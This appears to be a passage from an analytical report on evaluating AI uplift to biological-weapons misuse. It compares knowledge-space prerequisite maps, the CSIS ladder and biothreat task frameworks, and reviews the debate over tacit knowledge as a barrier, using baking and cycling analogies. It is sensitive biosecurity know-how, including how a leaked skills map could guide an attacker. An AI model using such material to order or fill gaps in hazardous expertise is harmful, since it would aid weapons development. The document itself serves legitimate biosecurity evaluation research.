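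### The ladder with missing rungs

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a simpler picture in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. An attacker climbs a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for them. The rungs are resources and expertise. The attacker starts with some, AI adds others, and the rest are still missing.

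The picture shows why the same model can matter more to one person than to another. In baking, for example, a person who has an oven and can knead may need only the arithmetic, which AI can supply. That help is not enough for someone without an oven.

The ladder can also include rungs that AI adds and the person never masters, whereas a prerequisite map records only what people can do unaided.

Nobody has tested the ladder, and its only stated source is the analysis of its author, an intern at CSIS. A ladder implies a fixed order, but CSIS does not say which rungs depend on which, or whether one can replace another. For instance, an attacker with money might hire a specialist and so need less expertise of their own.

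### Why a list of steps is not a map of knowledge

Training course designers distinguish the order in which people do tasks from the order in which they can learn them. George Mason University's teaching page *Some Basic Differences Between a Procedural Task Analysis and a Hierarchical Analysis* describes both. A procedural analysis follows a job from start to finish. In a hierarchical analysis, each task is a prerequisite for the one above it.

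Making bread involves weighing, mixing, kneading, shaping and baking, in that order. An apprentice who has only ever shaped loaves can do the fourth step and none of the others. If a researcher mistook the order of the steps for the order in which people must learn them, the resulting map would exclude this apprentice's knowledge state. It would allow only six states, from having none of the skills to having all five. If people can learn the five skills in any order, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states, and the map would wrongly exclude 26 of them.

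An adaptive test based on that map would also misjudge the apprentice. After they failed at weighing, it would rate them as almost certainly unable to shape a loaf and might never test that skill.

Some necessary knowledge is not itself a step. For example, recipes don't list understanding proportions, but a baker needs to understand them to scale a recipe without help. The same knowledge might be useful in several steps, and one step might require several kinds of knowledge. Tasks can also require equipment, and a baker without an oven can't bake however much they know.

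The steps that Hong and colleagues scored in Active Site's trial have the same limitation. They show how far people got, but someone who stopped early may have been able to do a later step.

Researchers can sometimes derive a map of knowledge from a description of the steps. *Algorithms for the adaptive assessment of procedural knowledge and skills* (Brancaccio, de Chiusole and Stefanutti, 2023) describes a branch of the theory that uses two separate structures. A problem space represents the ways of solving a set of problems, and a knowledge space represents the skills needed to solve them.

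Stefanutti (2018), in *On the assessment of procedural knowledge*, proved that the possible knowledge states for a problem space form a learning space, and gave an algorithm for finding them. The paper's example is the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. Roughly speaking, someone who can solve a puzzle in four moves should also be able to solve the three-move puzzle that remains after the first move, so the shorter puzzle is a prerequisite for the longer one.

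This works because researchers can list every arrangement of the balls and every permitted move. They cannot do the same for laboratory work, where a correct action can still fail and people may find unexpected ways to recover. A longer or more careful list of tasks would not remove that difficulty.

### Comparing the structures

The last column of the table describes maps of the kind used in schools.

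| | Biothreat framework | James Zhang's taxonomy | CSIS ladder | Prerequisite map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the units? | Tasks, grouped into elements and categories, with questions below them | Six attributes of an attacker, divided into tiers | Resources and expertise | Items that a person can master |
| Is the order specified? | Only loosely, with loops | Yes, from low to high within each attribute | The picture implies an order but does not define it | Yes, by prerequisites |
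| Can there be alternative routes? | Yes | Not within an attribute | Not shown | Yes |
| Does it measure a person's starting state? | No | No, evaluators assume it | No | Yes, it is estimated from answers |
| Have researchers tested the structure on data? | They tested one model's answers, but not how the tasks depend on one another | Past cases inform the tiers for money and time, but nobody has tested the knowledge tiers on people | No | Yes, in school subjects, though few individual links have had a strict test |

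None of the three published frameworks measures what a person knows at the start, as the prerequisite map does, so none can show which missing knowledge an AI model supplied. They do cover things the map leaves out, such as money, time and equipment. A map could not replace them, because many people who know enough to do something still lack the means to do it.

The comparison does not show that a prerequisite map would work in a hazardous field. Teachers can judge that a student who fails one problem will also fail another because they have watched many students try both. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, none of their experts has planned or carried out a biological attack. The experts have to reason from past cases, and a map they drew would be at least as uncertain as their list of tasks.

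*The Computational Assessment Stack* criticizes existing maps even in education. Developers usually build each map for a single purpose and choose one way of dividing the subject, although others may be equally reasonable. The finished map does not show how uncertain that choice was. In an uplift study, the conclusion about which gap the AI filled could therefore depend partly on who drew the map.

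### When a map could guide misuse

ALEKS uses a student's outer fringe to choose what the student could study next. A map of a hazardous subject would let a researcher identify a participant's missing knowledge, but a would-be attacker who obtained it could use it as ALEKS does, to find what to learn next. A more accurate map would therefore be a better guide to misuse. This could be true even if every item were public, because the map would save people the work of selecting and ordering them.

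AI could make a leaked map more dangerous. In Steiner and Hochweber's test on school mathematics, language models were far better at using a map than at reconstructing one. If the same is true in other subjects, a leaked map would give a model information it could not reliably reconstruct.

Ackerman and colleagues worried that their list of tasks could become a "blueprint" for an attack, so they restricted the ordered list to vetted users. They published the categories and elements, which they considered too general to add much to what was already public. After a further review, they withheld the details of four of the nine categories from the public version. People with an established record in AI safety can ask for the full outline.

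Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model in their pilot because it refused only about 8% of the prompts. They also did not list the prompts that produced the most dangerous answers, and their prompt set has no answer key that could leak.

The other frameworks are much less detailed, so less of their content needs to be withheld. James Zhang proposes a public registry of attacker profiles and evaluation results, with some dual-use information removed. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for others to audit them, but withhold instructions that would enable misuse.

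These restrictions seem justified, but they prevent outsiders from repeating a test on an unnamed model or checking whether a secret list of tasks is complete. Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a prerequisite map, because researchers need many learners' answers to find its mistakes. In a hazardous field, testing even one link could require finding or training dozens of people with the abilities that safeguards are meant to keep from spreading.

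## Skills that are hard to write down

A prerequisite map can contain only skills that someone has identified and knows how to test. Practical skills are often hard to identify and to test. A good baker may know by touch when dough is ready but be unable to explain how. An expert mapping the skills of baking might leave this one out, and a written test could not detect it. Such skills are also central to a dispute about AI and biological weapons. Some researchers think that a lack of them will stop most novices, whatever information a model provides, while others think it is unwise to rely on this.

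### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side on which they are starting to fall, and Polanyi gave the rule they follow without knowing it:

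radius of the curve ∝ speed² ÷ angle of imbalance

A cyclist who doubles their speed while leaning at the same angle must follow a curve with four times the radius. Few cyclists have heard of this rule, and it would be little use to beginners because they couldn't do the calculation fast enough to keep their balance.

The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that the term covers several different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, insists on three kinds, which differ in what keeps the knowledge from becoming explicit:

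- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. As the blog Commoncog puts it in its summary of the scheme, some people don't know how to explain what they know, and others don't want to. A bakery's recipe card may also fail to mention that the left side of the oven runs hot, simply because everyone who works there knows.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as keeping a bicycle upright.
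- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in that society. Cycling through a city takes some of it, for example to judge whether a driver's nod means "go ahead".

Collins thinks the relational kind is the key to telling the three apart. His first paper, published in 1974, was about scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from written sources alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Part of what they learned was ordinary detail that nobody had thought to publish, so their experience doesn't prove that some knowledge cannot be written down.

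Knowledge can also be tacit without being difficult to acquire. Most children learn to ride a bicycle fairly quickly, although neither they nor their parents can explain how they do it. Advanced mathematics is almost entirely written down, yet few people master it. So we can't tell how many people will fail to learn a skill just from knowing that it is tacit.

### The case for a strong barrier

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the view that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier to making biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, writes that each new biological technology since the 1980s has prompted warnings that untrained people would soon be able to make weapons, and that AI is the latest example. She argues that weapons programmes struggled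 to build up tacit knowledge, fit the stages of the work together and adapt methods to local conditions, and that access to technology was never the main obstacle.

Her main evidence comes from two Soviet biological weapons that one institute designed and other facilities had to produce. Those facilities received detailed protocols and samples, but their staff could not produce either weapon until the designers came to help. One plant took five years to achieve production. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but the plant still needed three more years of experiments to adapt the protocol to its own equipment, staff and surroundings.

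This is good evidence that written instructions can be insufficient even for trained staff with state support. It is less clear what the visitors supplied. They may have passed on physical skills that nobody could have described. They may also have supplied details missing from the protocol, as in the laser case. An AI model might be able to give the second kind of help if the information was in its training data. The case also concerns industrial production in a secretive state decades ago, so it's an uncertain guide to what one person could do in a laboratory today.

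Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a novice cannot tell good AI advice from bad. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in Active Site's transcripts partly supports this, though 2026 models avoid several of those mistakes. She would reply that even perfect instructions do not give anyone laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust a method to a new place.

She also argues that a team that works together for years develops "communal knowledge", which no member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits of working and reasoning also hold knowledge. Covert programmes struggle to build either kind, because they usually start with little expertise and their secrecy measures make it harder for members to learn.

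Finally, she objects that most assessments of AI cover only the first stage of a weapon's development. This applies to the uplift trials described above, which test a few tasks at most. But nobody could responsibly run an experiment on the whole process, so historical cases will probably remain the only direct evidence for this part of her argument. There are few such cases, and they differ in many ways besides the participants' tacit knowledge.

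Olvera argues more narrowly in *Tacit Knowledge* that individuals learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, which reading cannot replace. Active Site's trial is a partial counterexample, because over half of the control group succeeded at cell culture with the internet and no mentor.

### The case that people overrate the barrier

Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They list what makes a technical project succeed, drawing on past efforts to document difficult laboratory procedures and on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work for an attack. They argue that language models can describe the elements on this list in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a hazardous procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

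A single success refutes the claim that no individual can do such work without a team. It shows very little about how often people succeed, because those who try and give up seldom leave a record that anyone studies. The conversations with the models are limited in a different way, because no novice tried to act on the answers. Polanyi's rule for cyclists is also accurate, but knowing it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Brent and McKelvey conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, which is more than a check on the accuracy of the instructions can support.

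Jia and colleagues at SecureBio point out that writers use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a basic laboratory tool to the judgement of a leading specialist. They argue that grouping these skills together makes the easy ones look as forbidding as the hard ones, and they propose a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgement. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, since it usually takes years of practice and access to mentors. But they think that a skill matters for security only if a dangerous outcome depends on it, and that some expert judgement may be unnecessary.

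The seven authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. To show that basic skills are common, they note that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022 and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. A few teenagers have done genetic work at home.

Those figures show that basic laboratory competence is not rare. They are weaker evidence about a person working alone, because most students have teachers and use laboratories that someone else has equipped. The teenagers were closer to working alone, but their stories are anecdotes, and we do not know how many others tried and failed. Active Site's cell culture result is better evidence on this point than anything in the article, although the researchers had stocked that laboratory too.

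*When AI outgrows our best scientists* (2026), Donoughe's farewell post as director of SecureBio's AI group, treats how much expertise is irreducibly tacit as an open empirical question. The group's work so far suggests to Donoughe that scientists overestimate both how hard it is to put their knowledge into a usable form and how much they agree with one another. If so, some of what experts call intuition is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. The post gives no data, so readers cannot check how large the overestimate is or which skills it concerns.

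The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* falls between the two camps. It says that discussions of biological weapons have often overlooked tacit knowledge, and that instructions from a chatbot are unlikely to be enough. But it adds that more interactive training and more automation could weaken this barrier. Automation would do so by removing the need for anyone to learn the steps a machine performs.

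### Where the two sides differ

Part of the dispute comes from incompatible ways of dividing the subject.

| | Kinds of tacit knowledge | Basis of the division |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | Relational, somatic, collective | Why nobody has made it explicit |
| Jia and colleagues | Weak, somatic, communal, then a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgement | Why it is hard to express, then how hard it is to acquire |
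| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Personal, communal, organisational | Who holds it |

A baker's feel for dough is somatic in the first scheme and personal in the third, and it might fall near the easy end of SecureBio's spectrum. Two people could agree about how bakers acquire this feel and still disagree about whether "tacit knowledge" is a strong barrier.

The words for group knowledge are especially confusing. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book on the subject, explains that Collins locates collective knowledge in society as a whole. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses "communal knowledge" for what belongs to one particular team. If a bakery replaced its entire staff with strangers from the same town, the newcomers would share the town's language and customs but lack whatever the old team had worked out together.

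The two sides also consider different projects. Jia and colleagues ask whether a non-expert could complete a laboratory protocol, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks whether a group could build and sustain a whole weapons programme. Basic laboratory skills could be easy to learn, as SecureBio says, even if complete programmes remain as difficult as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. Their policy conclusions still conflict. SecureBio warns against treating inexperience as a safeguard, and she warns against regulating a technology on the basis of worst-case fears.

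They agree more about what research they want. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants data from watching scientists who use AI in their experiments, including the problems they run into and how they solve them. Donoughe wants researchers to study people and AI models working together in real laboratories as well as in controlled trials. He expects the trials to overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others.

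### Testing what people cannot explain

Relational knowledge is the easiest of the three kinds to put on a map, because someone can turn it into a question. Written tests have begun to do this. A post published with Donoughe's describes World Class Biology, a SecureBio test on which experts score under 15%, often because the answers depend on insights that are unpublished or hard to find. Someone evidently wrote those insights down well enough to grade answers.

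James Zhang cites an OpenAI evaluation from August 2025 that scored models on "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" in biology. The best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. The models answered in text, so the result provides no evidence about physical skill.

To assess a physical skill, an examiner has to watch someone perform it or inspect the result. Medical schools have long done this. Karolinska Institutet's *How to assess clinical skills* lists several methods, including exams in which students carry out specific tasks at a series of stations, and direct observation of procedures in a real clinic. A station with a clear pass mark could serve as an item on a prerequisite map, and neither the student nor the examiner would have to explain the skill.

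But the examiner can only test skills that someone has thought to include. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that people may be unaware of actions that are essential to their success, and may pass them on to a colleague without either person noticing. An expert asked to draw a map would leave such actions out. Performance data might show that something was missing, but not what.

Physical results also depend on the equipment. Suppose half of a group of bakers have mastered a certain loaf, and the rest succeed by luck 5% of the time. In a reliable oven, a skilled baker fails 10% of the time, so one bad loaf lowers the probability that a baker has the skill from 50% to about 10%. In an erratic oven, where a skilled baker fails 40% of the time, one bad loaf lowers it only to about 30%, and it would take three to bring it below 10%. The figure of three assumes the failures are independent, which they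 would not be if the oven was always too hot.

Researchers could list baking in a familiar oven and baking in an unfamiliar one as separate items on the map. This would be the accurate way to draw it if adapting to local conditions is as large a part of the work as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. It would also make the map much larger, since five skills in four kitchens would produce 20 items.

Fast, clear feedback also makes a skill easier to learn alone. A bicycle wobbles as soon as the rider makes a mistake, so beginners can correct themselves without a teacher. When a loaf fails hours after kneading, a beginner can't tell from the result which step went wrong. Two skills with identical prerequisites could therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to learn alone. A standard map would not show this difference, although it affects how much an AI model could help. A model that diagnosed the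 loaf from a photograph might speed up learning without supplying any of the skills on the map.

### Mastery that comes in degrees

Physical skills are poorly described as either mastered or not. Two cycling skills, for example, can each be divided into three levels. For balance, level 0 is falling off, level 1 is riding with both hands on the handlebars, and level 2 is riding with one. For signalling a turn by hand, level 0 is being unable to do it, level 1 is doing it on an empty road, and level 2 is doing it in traffic.

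Nobody can signal without taking a hand off the handlebars, so both higher levels of signalling require level 2 in balance. This leaves five of the nine combinations of levels possible. A map with the single item "can ride a bicycle" would put riders at balance levels 1 and 2 in the same state, although only those at level 2 are ready to learn to signal.

The mathematics for such maps exists. In *On the polytomous generalization of knowledge space theory*, Stefanutti, Anselmi and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions that a structure with more than two levels per item (a "polytomous" structure) must satisfy for the main theorems to carry over. In *Towards a competence-based polytomous knowledge structure theory*, Stefanutti, Spoto and colleagues (2023) added underlying skills, so that someone with some of the skills an item needs can earn partial credit. Their examples cover agreement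 scales, partial credit and misconceptions.

Grading makes the statistics more demanding. With two levels, each item has two error rates, one for slips and one for lucky guesses. With *L* levels, a person at any true level may appear to be at any of the others, so the number of error rates per item is:

*L* × (*L* − 1)

Four levels therefore mean 12 error rates for each item, and a map of only ten items would have 120.

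The statistical model for graded items was tried on an anxiety questionnaire, using 3,673 people's answers to ten questions with four possible answers each. The model used 148 of the 1,048,576 possible answer patterns as its states. Only seven of the 1,000 people in the final test chose the highest answer to one of the questions, so some of the estimates for that question were very imprecise. The top levels of a hard physical skill would probably cause the same problem, since few people reach them. No published study appears to have applied the graded theory to physical skill.

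### Procedures as paths through a puzzle

The branch of the theory that deals with procedures has had more testing, all of it apparently on puzzles and games. Its statistical models use every move a person makes as well as the final result. Stefanutti, de Chiusole and Brancaccio (2021) developed the first of these models in *Markov solution processes* and checked it in a simulation and two studies of people solving the Tower of London puzzle. According to *Two Markov solution process models for the assessment of planning*, a version in which people plan the whole solution before the first move fits those aged 14 and over better, while a version in which they plan as they go fits children aged four to eight better.

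Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2026), in *An application of procedural knowledge space theory*, extended the approach to two-player games. They observed 148 people playing Pick-15, a numerical version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the winner is the first to hold three that add up to 15. The two games are equivalent because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15.

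The researchers compared detailed descriptions of the game with simplified ones that group equivalent positions together. The simplified descriptions fitted better for people who had played noughts and crosses before, which suggests that those players were reusing tactics they already knew. This is encouraging for maps of expertise, because the models could detect that past experience affected how people represented a new problem.

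The leap from there to laboratory work is still very large. The earlier successful applications that Brancaccio and Stefanutti list are the Tower of London, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about buckets of water, and mazes. In all of these, making a move takes almost no skill, so the models measure whether people choose the right moves. That could be useful for the planning part of a practical task. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the people in the AI group who requested materials for DNA assembly went wrong at that part. But the models would not measure how well anyone carried out the plan.

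Physical work can violate one of the theory's axioms, which requires that the same sequence of operations, starting from the same situation, always produce the same result. The axiom holds for coloured balls on pegs but not for bread, because ten minutes of kneading can produce firm dough one day and sticky dough the next. A researcher could restore the axiom by adding the flour, temperature and humidity to the description of the situation, but would have to know everything that affected the result. An experienced baker responds to some of these factors without being able to name them.

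Even with puzzles, a person who can solve every smaller problem along a route may still fail to put the solutions together. This is a small-scale version of the integration problem that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Testing the stages of a project separately can therefore overstate what someone could achieve from beginning to end.

### Skills spread over a team

Knowledge space theory describes individuals, and combining their knowledge states does not reliably show what they can do together. In the arithmetic example, Ben, who has memorised the procedure for common denominators without understanding fractions, is in state {a, b}. Carla can add and understands fractions but cannot multiply, so she is in {a, c}. Merging the two states gives {a, b, c}.

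Together, however, they have all four skills needed for d, adding fractions with different denominators. If they cooperate well, they can solve this problem, which neither could solve alone and which is missing from the merged state. Ana is also in state {a, b}, but she has not memorised the procedure for common denominators, so she and Carla could not solve d, even though their knowledge states are the same as the first pair's.

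A map of underlying skills would handle this case because it would record Ben's extra skill. But it would still represent a team's ability as the sum of its members' skills. A crew of rowers who have trained together may well beat eight slightly stronger rowers from different clubs, even though the stronger rowers have every individual skill that rowing requires. Testing each rower alone would miss the practised crew's ability to row in time with one another. The map would have to list that ability as belonging to the crew, and researchers would have to test it again whenever a member left.

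Team items would also require far more participants. A trial that needed 75 results per group would need 600 people per group if each team had eight members. The two laboratory trials that have published full results scored novices individually, and the teams in RAND's exercise only wrote plans. So there is no experimental evidence on whether an AI model can substitute for the knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes only an established team can have.
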